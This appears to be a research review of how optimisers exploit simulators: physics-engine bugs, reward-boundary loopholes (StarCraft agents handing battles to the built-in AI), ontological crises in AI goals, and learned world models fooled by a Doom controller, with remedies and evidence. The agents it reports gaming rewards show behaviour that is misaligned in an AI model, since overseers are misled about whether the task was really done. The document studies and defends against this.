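The averages are (80,000 × 24 + 5,000 × 41) / 85,000 = 25 minutes for the railway and (80,000 × 26 + 15,000 × 45) / 95,000 = 29 minutes for the buses. The railway wins in the first simulator and the buses win in the second.

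In the first simulator, carrying people who cannot drive counts against the buses, because their trips are slow and raise the average. If the 10,000 extra passengers had stayed at home, the average for the buses would have been 27.1 minutes. Nearly half of the railway's four-minute lead therefore comes from leaving those people without a trip.

The second simulator also depends on a judgement, because somebody chose the rate of one minute per 1,000 trips. The buses win if the rate is above 0.4 minutes and lose if it is below. The first simulator in effect sets the rate at zero.

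Bhamidipaty and colleagues studied rankings that reverse because a simulator gets the transitions wrong. Here both simulators have perfect transitions, so traffic data would not show which ranking is right. The second simulator would at least give a city council a rate to argue about, which the first would not.

### When a better model lacks the old categories

The council could repair the first simulator by adding a count. A harder problem arises when the goal refers to a category that a newer model lacks or divides differently. For example, "trips by people who cannot drive" is a clear enough category until driverless cars arrive. The makers must then decide whether to count a blind passenger's trip alone by car.

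In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) poses a much purer version of the problem, in which the task is to specify an AI that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as possible. He measures diamond by the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. He chose this goal because it seems to have a precise physical definition, so any remaining difficulty could not be due to the complexity of human values.

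A companion essay, *ontology identification*, imagines that the programmers know about atoms but not about what is inside them. They build an AI to increase the amount of diamond, but it can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, and its goal counts only carbon atoms of that kind. Experiments then reveal nuclear and quantum physics. No universe the AI can consider has such laws, so its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the AI's camera. Only carbon outside the simulation would then count towards its goal, so the AI would try to increase the diamond there, and nobody can predict what that would lead it to do in our world.

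A person would redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. The essay calls this utility rebinding and treats it as an unsolved problem, because nobody had a general formula for it. Rebinding can also require new decisions about value. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons would not determine whether it counts. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, but writing it required already knowing about them.

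#### Translating a goal between models

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) had already named the general problem and tried to solve a small case of it. An ontology is an agent's model of what exists and what states the world can be in. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal may no longer be well defined. For example, programmers might give an agent the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without atoms, it has nothing to measure.

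De Blanc's proposal is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, and then use the old scores:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

Here U is the score of a state, and φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s translates into the old state o. An algorithm searches for φ and a second translation in the opposite direction that together let each model imitate the other as closely as possible, both in how actions change the state and in what the agent would see.

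De Blanc tested this on a corridor that an agent believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the algorithm matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore kept its score of 1 and every other cell scored 0, as most people would expect.

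The same figures give a less obvious result for a goal that de Blanc did not consider, which is to stand in the third of the four cells. That cell was both third from the left and second from the right, but in the longer corridor those are different cells. Under de Blanc's translation, the second from the right scores 1 and the third from the left scores about 0.5, so the agent would go to the second from the right even if its programmer had meant the third from the left.

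De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. Defining a goal entirely by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the problem, since those stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the outside world, and an agent might manipulate the readings instead.

In ordinary robotics, an engineer who replaces a physics engine also rewrites the reward to match. The problem becomes serious when a system revises its own model without such help. *Ontology identification* argues that the problem would arise long before an AI discovered any new physics, because a more efficient way of representing diamonds would be enough to cause it.

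### Human priorities without people

A simulator can reflect human priorities without containing any information about people. Parker notes that climate modellers put more effort into surface temperatures and droughts than into the average height of the 200-millibar pressure surface, a level high in the atmosphere. They do this because temperature and drought matter much more socially and economically. The resulting model may contain only equations for air, water and ice, but its makers still worked hardest to get right the things people care about.

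Kumar and Garrabrant worried about what a system learns. An optimiser working inside such a climate model would struggle to work out what would impress an inspector, so their case for independent audits could still hold. But the audit would be independent only of the system, and inspectors who share the priorities of the simulator's makers are likely to overlook the same things. In the transit example, inspectors who thought only about travel time would approve the railway.

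## How optimisers exploit hand-written physics engines

If exploits are defects that engineers can remove, they should become rarer as physics engines mature. But if a strong optimiser can exploit any incomplete simulator, each repair should mostly change which exploit it finds next. Researchers have run optimisers inside physics engines since the early 1990s, so we can check both predictions against a long record, although much of it is anecdotal.

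### Two collections of anecdotes

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Lehman, Clune and colleagues gathered stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32. Everyone behind a chosen story became a co-author, so the people who ran the experiments vouch for the accounts.

Dharna and colleagues followed this in August 2026 with a sequel that covers machine learning as a whole. They asked for cases on social media and through their own networks, and wrote to researchers who they thought might have one. Sixteen of their 26 cases are new, and the other ten come from papers, interviews and blog posts. Some of the cases don't involve physics engines, such as a circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers and an agent that exploited a learned model of Doom.

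Both collections are good evidence that a kind of exploit exists, but not of how common it is. Both calls asked for surprises, so people had little reason to submit results that went as planned. Another bias works in the opposite direction. As Lehman and colleagues explain, researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish only the final experiment, so most cases never reach the literature.

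### Free energy from the time step

Each time step of a physics engine introduces a small error, which depends on the integration method. The simplest method, explicit Euler, uses the position and velocity at the start of a step to calculate both at the end. Its effect on energy is easiest to see with a weight on a spring. The weight's acceleration is −w²x, where x is its displacement and w is its frequency in radians per second. One step of length h gives

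new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x

The weight's energy is proportional to E = v² + w²x². With the new values in this formula, the terms that contain both x and v cancel:

new E = (v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)² = (1 + (wh)²) × E

Every step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (wh)², whereas a real spring would gain no energy. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a weight with w = 2, which takes about 3 seconds per cycle, gains 0.04% per step, or about 4% per second. A weight with w = 50, which completes about eight cycles per second, gains 25% per step and has more than nine times its initial energy after a tenth of a second.

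Karl Sims ran into this error in the early 1990s while evolving virtual creatures built from blocks. In one experiment, the creatures swam through simulated water and the fastest were selected to reproduce. The program used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary strokes. But Lehman and colleagues recount that creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. A twitching limb is more complicated than a spring, but the formula shows why twitching exploited the error better than paddling did. For small steps, energy grows at a rate proportional to the square of the frequency, so a part that twitches 25 times as often gains energy from the error 625 times as fast.

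Shortening the steps enough to bring the fast weight's gain down to 4% per second would have meant computing 625 times as many of them. Sims's published version of the system used a more accurate method, which estimated its own error and adjusted the step length.

Changing the order of the calculation is a repair that takes less computation. MuJoCo computes the new velocity first and then uses it to move the body. For the weight on a spring, this keeps the quantity v² + w²x² − hw²xv exactly constant, which holds the energy within fixed limits as long as wh is below 2. If the fast weight starts from rest, its energy stays between 80% and 133% of the starting value however long the simulation runs. Better engines have closed this exploit for most movements, but with a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy of anything that vibrates faster than 200 radians per second still grows without limit.

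In a later project, the optimiser could influence the simulator's time step. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of small cells, to travel across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator took longer steps for robots with fewer cells, which it classed as more stable. Robots evolved with so few cells that, during one long step, their lowest cells sank into the floor before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells out with a corrective force, which gave the robots free energy and made them vibrate and drift along. The researchers raised the minimum robot size, changed how the simulator set the time step and increased the damping at the ground.

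### Numbers too large to store

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to write software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable that runs to two drums, and the software controls how hard the drums brake as the aircraft slows. A good program stopped the aircraft quickly without putting much stress on it, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

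Lehman and colleagues trace the result to overflow, which happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space that stores it. A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold whole numbers only up to 65,535, so it stores 65,536 as 0. When a program braked with enormous force, the simulator sometimes recorded no force and gave it a perfect score. In reality, the landing would have been extremely violent.

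A general fix for overflow is for the software to check whether a result fits and fail the run if it does not. Feldt also saw that programmers could use evolution to test their software, because it can find bugs that they miss. Feldt's work on this idea helped to start the field of search-based software engineering.

### Contact and actuation

When two bodies overlap, the engine has to push them apart. If it removes an overlap of depth d in time t, they separate at a speed of about d/t. Removing a 2-centimetre overlap over 40 milliseconds gives half a metre per second, while removing it in 4 milliseconds gives 5 metres per second.

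*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports launches of this kind in robot benchmarks. In one task, after a robot placed a can in a basket and let go, the can shot out at 22 metres per second although no part of the robot was touching it. The researchers traced the launch to PhysX, a widely used physics engine. Its distance calculation treated any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as having no area, and some triangles in the basket's thin wall were smaller than that. PhysX therefore calculated that the can was about 2 centimetres inside the wall when the two were not touching, and it removed the whole imaginary overlap in a single 4-millisecond step.

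To compare engines and settings, the researchers placed the can in the basket in 300 positions, without a robot. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and ended up at least 4 centimetres away.

| Engine and setting in the test by Zhou and colleagues | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Time to remove the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, as in the benchmark | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
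| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, faster contact response | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

The user's settings mattered about as much as the choice of engine. MuJoCo normally separates bodies gently, but changing one setting made it throw the can out in 42% of positions.

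These tests used policies that had already been trained, so they show that free energy was available, not that an optimiser learned to use it. But a few successes depended on it. On the five tasks where launches were most common, one policy had 19 successful episodes that contained a launch, and 10 of them failed when the researchers replayed the same actions with gentler separation. Reinforcement learning would still have rewarded those 10 episodes as successes.

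Other optimisers did learn to use contact errors. When Sims rewarded jumping, creatures evolved to knock the corners of two of their body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. In the video game NERO, players built walls so that their evolving robots would learn to walk around them. The robots instead learned to wiggle straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. In both cases the programmers fixed the code, and the characters then learned more realistic ways of moving.

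The hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe produced two more exploits in MuJoCo. Two teams of agents played among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the barricades. Some hiders then pushed a ramp into the corner of the play area at just the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. MuJoCo's slightly soft contacts probably made this possible. If so, thicker walls or stiffer contacts would make it harder.

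The seekers' exploit came instead from how the game's designers had made the agents move. The seekers moved a box next to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, jumped onto the box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter. A real runner moves forward by pushing back against the ground, but these agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. A new release of MuJoCo would not stop the surfing, but limiting that force to agents with their feet on the floor would.

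### Missing boundaries

Before the researchers enclosed the play area, the hiders took a movable wall with them and ran backwards behind it endlessly, so that the seekers could not see them. This did not depend on a fault in the physics. The designers had imagined that the game would take place among the boxes.

In another case from Dharna and colleagues, researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Each agent controlled one soldier and received a reward when its team won. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft then handed the soldiers to its built-in AI, which played fairly well and won the battles for them. The rewards rose steadily, and the researchers at first thought the agents were learning to fight. They later changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in AI could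 no longer take over.

An optimiser can also exploit the lack of a limit on memory use. For a class at the University of Texas in 1997, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One student evolved a neural network that could choose very distant squares, and Lehman and colleagues report that it learned to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. Limiting the size of the board would have prevented this, but it would also have changed the task, which was to play on an infinite one.

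### Walking without feet

Designers also make assumptions about how a body will move. Sumeet Batra and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid to learn as many different gaits as possible, and they sorted the gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). They thought a value of 0 for both feet was impossible, because a walker has to stand on something.

The usual version of this task ends the episode when the humanoid's torso drops too low. When Batra and colleagues removed that rule, the humanoid fell over at once and glided along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground. A simulated six-legged robot similarly surprised Antoine Cully and colleagues by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

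The right fix depends on what the designer wanted. Restoring the height rule eliminates the hip-glider. But Cully's team was building a collection of gaits that a damaged robot could fall back on, and a robot with broken feet might well need to walk on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list the elbow gait as a valid solution that exceeded expectations, not as a bug. Its score did not depend on a physics error, so it might also work on hardware, although a simulator that does not model wear would not show the damage to the elbows.

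Optimisers can also exploit assumptions about the starting position. When Sims rewarded creatures for average speed over ten seconds on land, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to go further. Sims then let each creature settle before starting the clock. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (2001), describe creatures that started folded and unfolded in one direction. Unfolding moved the centre of mass, which Taylor and Massey used to measure distance. They tried other measures, such as the distance covered by the body part that had moved least, but creatures could often score well on any of them without moving as intended.

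### The same problem in engineering design

Engineers who optimise structures had met another form of the problem. In topology optimisation, a program decides where to put a limited amount of material to make a part, such as a bracket, as stiff as possible. It divides the available space into small squares called finite elements, makes each one solid or empty, and calculates how the part deforms under a load. The resulting designs often contained checkerboard patches of solid and empty squares.

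Díaz and Sigmund showed in 1995 that the checkerboard pattern came from the calculation. Simple elements with nodes only at their corners greatly overestimate a checkerboard's stiffness. Two solid squares that meet diagonally share a node, and the calculation treats it as a firm connection. If the sheet stretches evenly, every node moves as it would in a solid sheet, and each solid square resists just as strongly. Half the squares are solid, so the checkerboard appears to have half the stiffness of a full sheet, which is the most that any pattern can achieve with half the material. Real squares that met only at their corners would bend or break there, and the sheet would have almost no stiffness.

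Elements with more nodes mostly solve the checkerboard problem, as do filters that average each square with its neighbours. An engineer could get a good answer for a conventional bracket by using enough of the original elements, because conventional brackets do not contain checkerboards. The optimiser could produce any pattern, and it arrived at one that the elements approximated especially badly.

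Mark Drela described a related problem with airfoils, the cross-sections of wings, in 1998. A wing has to work over a range of speeds and angles, but a program can calculate its drag only for a sample of them. The optimised shapes had low drag at the sampled conditions and performed worse in between. This can happen even if the airflow calculation is perfect. Designers can sample more conditions, but a program that can adjust many details of the shape can still tune it to a long list of them. Designers may therefore also have to restrict how finely the program can adjust the shape.

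Optimisers can also exploit a missing limit on size. Lehman and colleagues mention an evolved lens system that performed twice as well as the best earlier designs and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

### What has changed as engines matured

In 1999 and early 2000, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system with MathEngine, a commercial physics engine, instead of writing the physics themselves. Some creatures still evolved movements that involved forces too large for the engine to handle, and numerical errors built up until their body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings, looked for impossibly high speeds and stopped any simulation that failed these checks. A later version of MathEngine was much more stable, but they found weaknesses in every engine they tried and expected any evolutionary system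 of this kind to need such checks.

An optimiser can find faults that people have missed through years of use. Q*bert was a decades-old arcade game when an evolutionary algorithm discovered a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score rise rapidly. The best score by an AI system went from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers did not know about the bug, though they had worked on a different version.

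Similar surprises still occur. In *EC surprising us again* (March 2026), a supervisor described a student's project on evolving soft robots. The graph of the best score rose steeply and then levelled off, exactly as it should. The supervisor knew the task was difficult and asked for a video, which showed the robot using a bug in the physics to fly away.

PhysX 5.4.0 has a fix for the false contacts, a far smaller threshold for ignoring a triangle, but the benchmark ran version 5.3.1. When Zhou and colleagues put the new threshold into the older version, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts at the five worst tasks, up from 89, and none of the 100 contained a launch. This supports the engineering view, since changing one number removed nearly all of the fault. But benchmark designers have a good reason to stay with an old version, because scores from different versions are hard to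 compare.

Some errors persist because of the settings users choose, often for speed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists overlapping bodies, spurious impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide among the errors a policy can learn to exploit. Which of these an optimiser can find depends on the user's settings for the time step, collision shapes, solver tolerance and contact softness. Soft contacts, for example, can let a part slide into a tight hole where a real part would jam.

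Mature engines are also much faster, so optimisers can make more attempts. *Physical AI* cites speedups of 100 to 1,000 times when the simulation and the training run on the same graphics processor. A larger search is more likely to include the rare attempt that triggers a bug, so an engine could yield more exploits even as it becomes more accurate.

Fixing one fault can leave others for an optimiser to exploit. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a model of interatomic forces that the physicists had checked carefully. The search put every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search found an arrangement that broke a different law of physics. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists then ended the collaboration. Sims's creatures, however, evolved many realistic ways of moving once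 he had fixed the faults they exploited.

Exploits therefore disappear one at a time, and a well-designed integration method can remove a whole family of them. But a more mature engine would have made little difference to the surfing seekers, the endless floor or the StarCraft boundary, because their causes were in the tasks, and people build new tasks all the time.

### How often it happens

Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprises are common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but the stories can't establish this because nobody knows how many experiments the field has run. Ninety submissions would be a lot from a thousand experiments but very few from a million. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their results surprise them, which would be a clear improvement but would miss every exploit that nobody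 noticed.

The best available counts measure how often engine faults occur, not how often optimisers exploit them. Zhou and colleagues found launches or similar contact errors in 80 of 2,060 episodes (about 4%) with one policy on a PhysX benchmark. The errors were concentrated in five tasks with thin-walled containers, where they appeared in 40 of the policy's 44 failures. On two MuJoCo benchmarks, the errors were much less violent and appeared in 2 of 400 episodes and 5 of 300. The tasks and policies differed, so these results are not a fair comparison of the engines. The errors mostly hurt the policies in these tests, and an optimiser that gained from them would presumably produce many more.

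To find out whether exploits become rarer, researchers would have to choose a list of tasks in advance, train the same optimiser on them in successive releases of an engine, and check every winner, including those that looked normal. One way to check is to replay the winner's recorded actions with a single setting changed, as Zhou and colleagues did. Contact magnifies small differences, so a legitimate success might also fail in a replay, and the researchers would need to measure how often this happens. Zhou and colleagues limited this problem by changing the setting only around the suspicious moment. The same change altered no outcomes in 133 episodes without errors.

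The experiment would also have to vary the size of the search. The engineering view predicts that exploits will become rarer with each release and stay rare when the optimiser gets more attempts, while the pessimistic view predicts that a large enough search will still find them in every release. A modest experiment could not rule out the pessimistic view, because even if 300 training runs produced no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as 1% per run.

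Replays would catch only exploits that depend on the engine's settings. The hiders' retreat would work just as well with shorter time steps or softer contacts, so someone would still have to watch the winning behaviour and decide whether it was what the designers intended.

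## What happens when the simulator is a learned model

When cans flew out of a basket in PhysX, researchers traced the fault to one threshold and changed it. A learned world model's errors come from millions or billions of network parameters acting together, so there is no such threshold to change. But nobody has to write its contact rules, and it can reproduce things that physics engines handle badly, such as a folding towel or a bag of gravel. A learned simulator could therefore have more or fewer errors for an optimiser to exploit than a physics engine.

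### Training the model and running it

Engineers first let a robot or a game character act, and record what it observed and what it did. The network then learns to estimate

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

which is the probability of the next observation, xₜ₊₁, given the observations x and actions a so far. To use the network as a simulator, engineers start it from a recorded image. The policy picks an action, the network predicts the next image, the policy acts on that prediction, and the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence is called a rollout.

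The reward usually has to come from a network too, because a physics engine stores the position of a box, but a video model produces only pixels. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system for training robots inside a video model, uses a second network to estimate the probability of success from each predicted image and gives a reward if the estimate is 50% or more. An optimiser can exploit errors in either network.

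Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why rollouts go wrong. The network takes its own predictions as input, so a small early error distorts everything that follows. And as the policy changes, it chooses actions that are rarer in the recordings. Their model's error, measured as visible difference from the true images, was 0.047 over 128 frames and 0.091 over 512. Longer rollouts are also more likely to contain an impossible event. A model that predicts eight frames at a time needs 64 predictions for 512 frames, and if each has a 1% chance of containing one, 47% of rollouts will contain at least one.

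The recordings are also biased towards success, because most come from people steering a robot through a task correctly. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common error in models trained on such data was "hallucinated success", where the model shows a grasp working although the real one failed. This error is particularly bad when an optimiser uses the model, because it gets rewarded for grasps that would fail in reality. A model trained on six hours of a robot playing with objects by itself predicted successful actions about as well as one trained on six hours of demonstrations, but had about 18% less error on missed grasps.

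Training tests a learned simulator's predictions only against recorded data. An optimiser can try any action, including ones the data doesn't cover, and Dharna and colleagues point out that the model's blind spots then work like new laws of physics.

### The Doom experiment

In the best-known example, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs shot by monsters on the far side of a room in the video game Doom. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 over 100 games.

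Their agent had three components.

- **V, for vision**, compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. It had about 4.4 million parameters.
- **M, for memory**, had about 1.7 million parameters and kept a hidden state, which is a running summary of what had happened so far. From this state, the current frame's code and the chosen action, it produced a probability distribution for the next code. It also predicted whether the agent would die.
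- **C, the controller**, turned the code and M's hidden state into an action. It had only 1,088 parameters.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a vision model (V) and a predictive model (M) on them. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a controller (C) to survive as long as possible inside M's predictions, without using the real game.

In early runs, the controller, C, found a way of moving that sometimes stopped the monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form, C moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. Moving like this has no such effect in the real game, but the learned model, M, was only an approximate copy of the game and could not even keep track of the number of monsters.

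Access to the hidden state made this easier. Someone playing Doom sees only the screen, but C also received the numbers from which M calculated its next prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player the game engine's internal memory. C could search for movements that pushed those numbers towards values from which M predicted no fireball. But hiding the numbers would also have removed useful information. In a separate car-racing task, a controller that received only V's codes averaged 632 points, while one that also received the hidden state averaged 906.

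#### Making the model less predictable

Their remedy was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks an unlikely code when it draws the next one at random from M's probabilities at each step. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the program never reached the less likely futures in which a fireball forms. At higher temperatures, fireballs appeared more often and moved less predictably, so a movement that suppressed one in one rollout might fail in the next.

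| Temperature | Average steps survived in the learned model | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent moving at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 beat the best earlier result, 820 steps. It also did better in the real game than in the simulator, where agents sometimes died for no visible reason. Raising the temperature further made the simulator too hard to learn from, although the resulting controller was more consistent from game to game.

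The remedy resembles domain randomization, and like it, had to be tested outside the simulator. Choosing the temperature with the best simulated score would have meant using 0.10, which did worst of the five in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could tell which setting worked only by playing 100 real games with each controller, which is easy with Doom but would be slow and possibly dangerous with a robot.

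### Ensembles, short rollouts and penalties

Raising the temperature adds noise everywhere, including where the model is accurate. Other remedies are meant to keep the policy away from places where the model is likely to be wrong.

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same recordings from different random starting points. The models tend to agree except where data are scarce. If an agent's training switches between them, an exploit has to work in several models. An ensemble also takes more computation, since five copies of a video model like the one in *WoVR* would have about 25 billion parameters. Models with the same data and design can still share an error. For example, if the recordings contain no missed grasps, all five may predict that every grasp succeeds.

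Short rollouts limit how far errors can build up. The model starts from a recorded situation and runs for only a few steps. With the 1% error rate above, a rollout of five predictions has about a 5% chance of containing an impossible event. But the policy learns little about consequences beyond those few steps unless another network estimates them, and that estimate can be wrong too. The policy also trains only on situations close to recorded ones.

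Jiang and colleagues use a variant that keeps the later part of the task by starting some rollouts shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail. The model then does not have to predict the whole approach first. Without these later starts, average success on two sets of simulated tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. Someone has to choose the starting point for each task, and the method needs recordings that reach that point.

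#### Paying less for doubtful predictions

A penalty for uncertainty replaces the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

where u(s, a) measures how uncertain the model is about action a in state s, for example by how much an ensemble's predictions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a quick grasp earns 10 points in simulation with an uncertainty of 3, and a slow grasp earns 7 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1 the quick grasp wins by 7 points to 6.5, and with λ = 2 the slow one wins by 6 to 4. If the quick grasp really works, the larger penalty has thrown away the better policy. The penalty gives up good but unfamiliar behaviour in return for protection against exploits.

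An uncertainty penalty also depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, tested this on 64 recorded episodes of a humanoid robot. They ran each model eight times per episode and compared the spread of its predictions with its error. The ratio of spread to error, ideally about 1, was 0.67 for a large video model and 0.28 for a much smaller model. Both were overconfident, and a penalty based on the smaller model's spread would have missed much of its error.

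Another approach is to train a separate network to detect bad predictions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, compared a video model's predictions with what really happened, scoring them on geometry, motion, appearance and image quality. The detector learned to estimate the combined error from the predicted frames, the actions and two earlier images, so it no longer needed to see the real outcome. Its output is a hallucination score H, and training uses the reward

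R̂ = (1 − α × H) × R

where R is the original reward and α is the strength of the discount. With α = 0.3, a success with a score of 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1.

This discount is milder than subtracting a penalty, because a hallucinated success still scores higher than a failure unless α × H reaches 1. The training algorithm reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. For example, in a hypothetical group of eight attempts, two really succeed, two are complete hallucinations with H = 1, and four fail. With α = 0.3, each hallucination scores 0.7, above the average of 0.425, so training still reinforces it, whereas with α = 1 it scores 0.

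Chen and colleagues tested the detector on 50 short clips that people had labelled. Given one hallucinated clip and one accurate one, it scored the hallucinated clip higher 94% of the time. The hallucinated clips tended to have better image quality, so poor image quality was a misleading warning sign. A person glancing at a rollout could easily trust it for looking good.

On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, the discount raised average success from 60.9% to 63.7%. The policies train inside a learned model of LIBERO and are tested in LIBERO itself, which stands in for reality. On one of the three groups of tasks, success fell slightly with α = 0.3 and rose with α = 1, so choosing the right strength again required results from outside the learned model. On a real humanoid, the full method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and *WoVR*, the method it builds on, in 29 of 40, a difference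 that could easily be due to chance. The detector is also a learned model, and a policy that trains against it for long enough might find hallucinations that it misses.

### Recording what the exploiting policy does

The most direct fix is to run the policy that exploits the model in the real world and add the results to the training data. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating this process for harder tasks in 2018, and Amigo and colleagues used it on a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to lift a box by its flexible handle.

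Researchers trained a video model with 1.4 billion parameters, beginning with 16.5 hours of recordings of a robot moving and handling objects without a fixed task. Reinforcement learning inside the model soon produced exploits. In one simulated rollout, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

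The researchers ran these policies on the real robot, where the box did not move, and trained the model further on the recordings. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of data, about a fifth of the final total. They also explored the model through a virtual-reality headset, looking for places where it behaved strangely, and recorded more data there.

The final policy, trained entirely inside the learned model without demonstrations, lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that copied human demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10, and one trained in the same learned model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, succeeded in only 1. The repair probably contributed to the final policy's success, but the evidence is a set of images showing that the box no longer teleports or slides in the same situations. Amigo and colleagues do not report how often a policy trained in the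 unrepaired model succeeded.

A repair like this takes more work than changing a threshold in PhysX, and it fixes only the exploits a policy has already found. It also requires running a policy on hardware when its makers expect it to misbehave, which is reasonable with a box on a table but not with a car in traffic.

#### Old data and new data

A comparison in *WoVR* shows why the source of the data matters. Jiang and colleagues trained a video model on 1,500 episodes from an initial policy, improved the policy inside the model, recorded 1,000 more episodes with the improved policy, and updated the model. In other runs, they trained the model only on episodes from the initial policy.

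| Data used to train the world model | Average success on two LIBERO task groups |
|---|---|
| No training in a world model | 50.0% |
| 1,500 episodes from the initial policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 episodes from the initial policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the initial policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

A thousand extra episodes from the old policy added 1.7 percentage points, while a thousand from the new policy added 6.7. Before the update, success inside the model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. After the update, the gap narrowed.

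Researchers accept exploitable models because training in them can raise success more than using the same number of episodes to train directly in the target environment. Across four groups of LIBERO tasks, direct reinforcement learning with 2,500 episodes raised success from 40.5% to 44.6%. *WoVR* used the same number of episodes, mostly to build a simulator in which the policy could practise much more, and reached 69.5%. On real hardware, success rose from 46 to 72 of 90 attempts on a Franka arm, and from 14 to 26 of 90 on a less precise arm.

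### Exploits that did little harm

Yin and colleagues at Princeton report that exploiting the model often doesn't make the real policy worse, although all these remedies assume it does. In their main experiment, they trained a video model on 30 hours of a robot arm playing with bowls, blocks, a towel and other objects. One AI model suggested tasks based on what was on the table, another controlled the arm, and the system could run for up to eight hours without supervision. They then improved policies trained on at most ten demonstrations inside the video model, which raised success on the real robot by up to 65%.

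In several comparison runs, the policy partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high rewards from false predictions. Yin and colleagues write that the resulting policies "often still transferred well to the real robot". They don't say how often, and elsewhere they report that policies exploiting a model trained on demonstrations became less successful in the real world. Even so, the successful transfers were observed on physical robots, which suggests that a policy can exploit the learned model and still be useful.

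Their explanation is that training teaches the policy both something useful about the task and responses to hallucinated situations. If a carrot splits in two only inside the model, then on a real table the policy never uses what it learned to do with the second carrot. In Doom, by contrast, fireballs form in every real game, so the controller kept meeting the situation in which its trick failed. It had also never learned to dodge, because it had survived in simulation without needing to.

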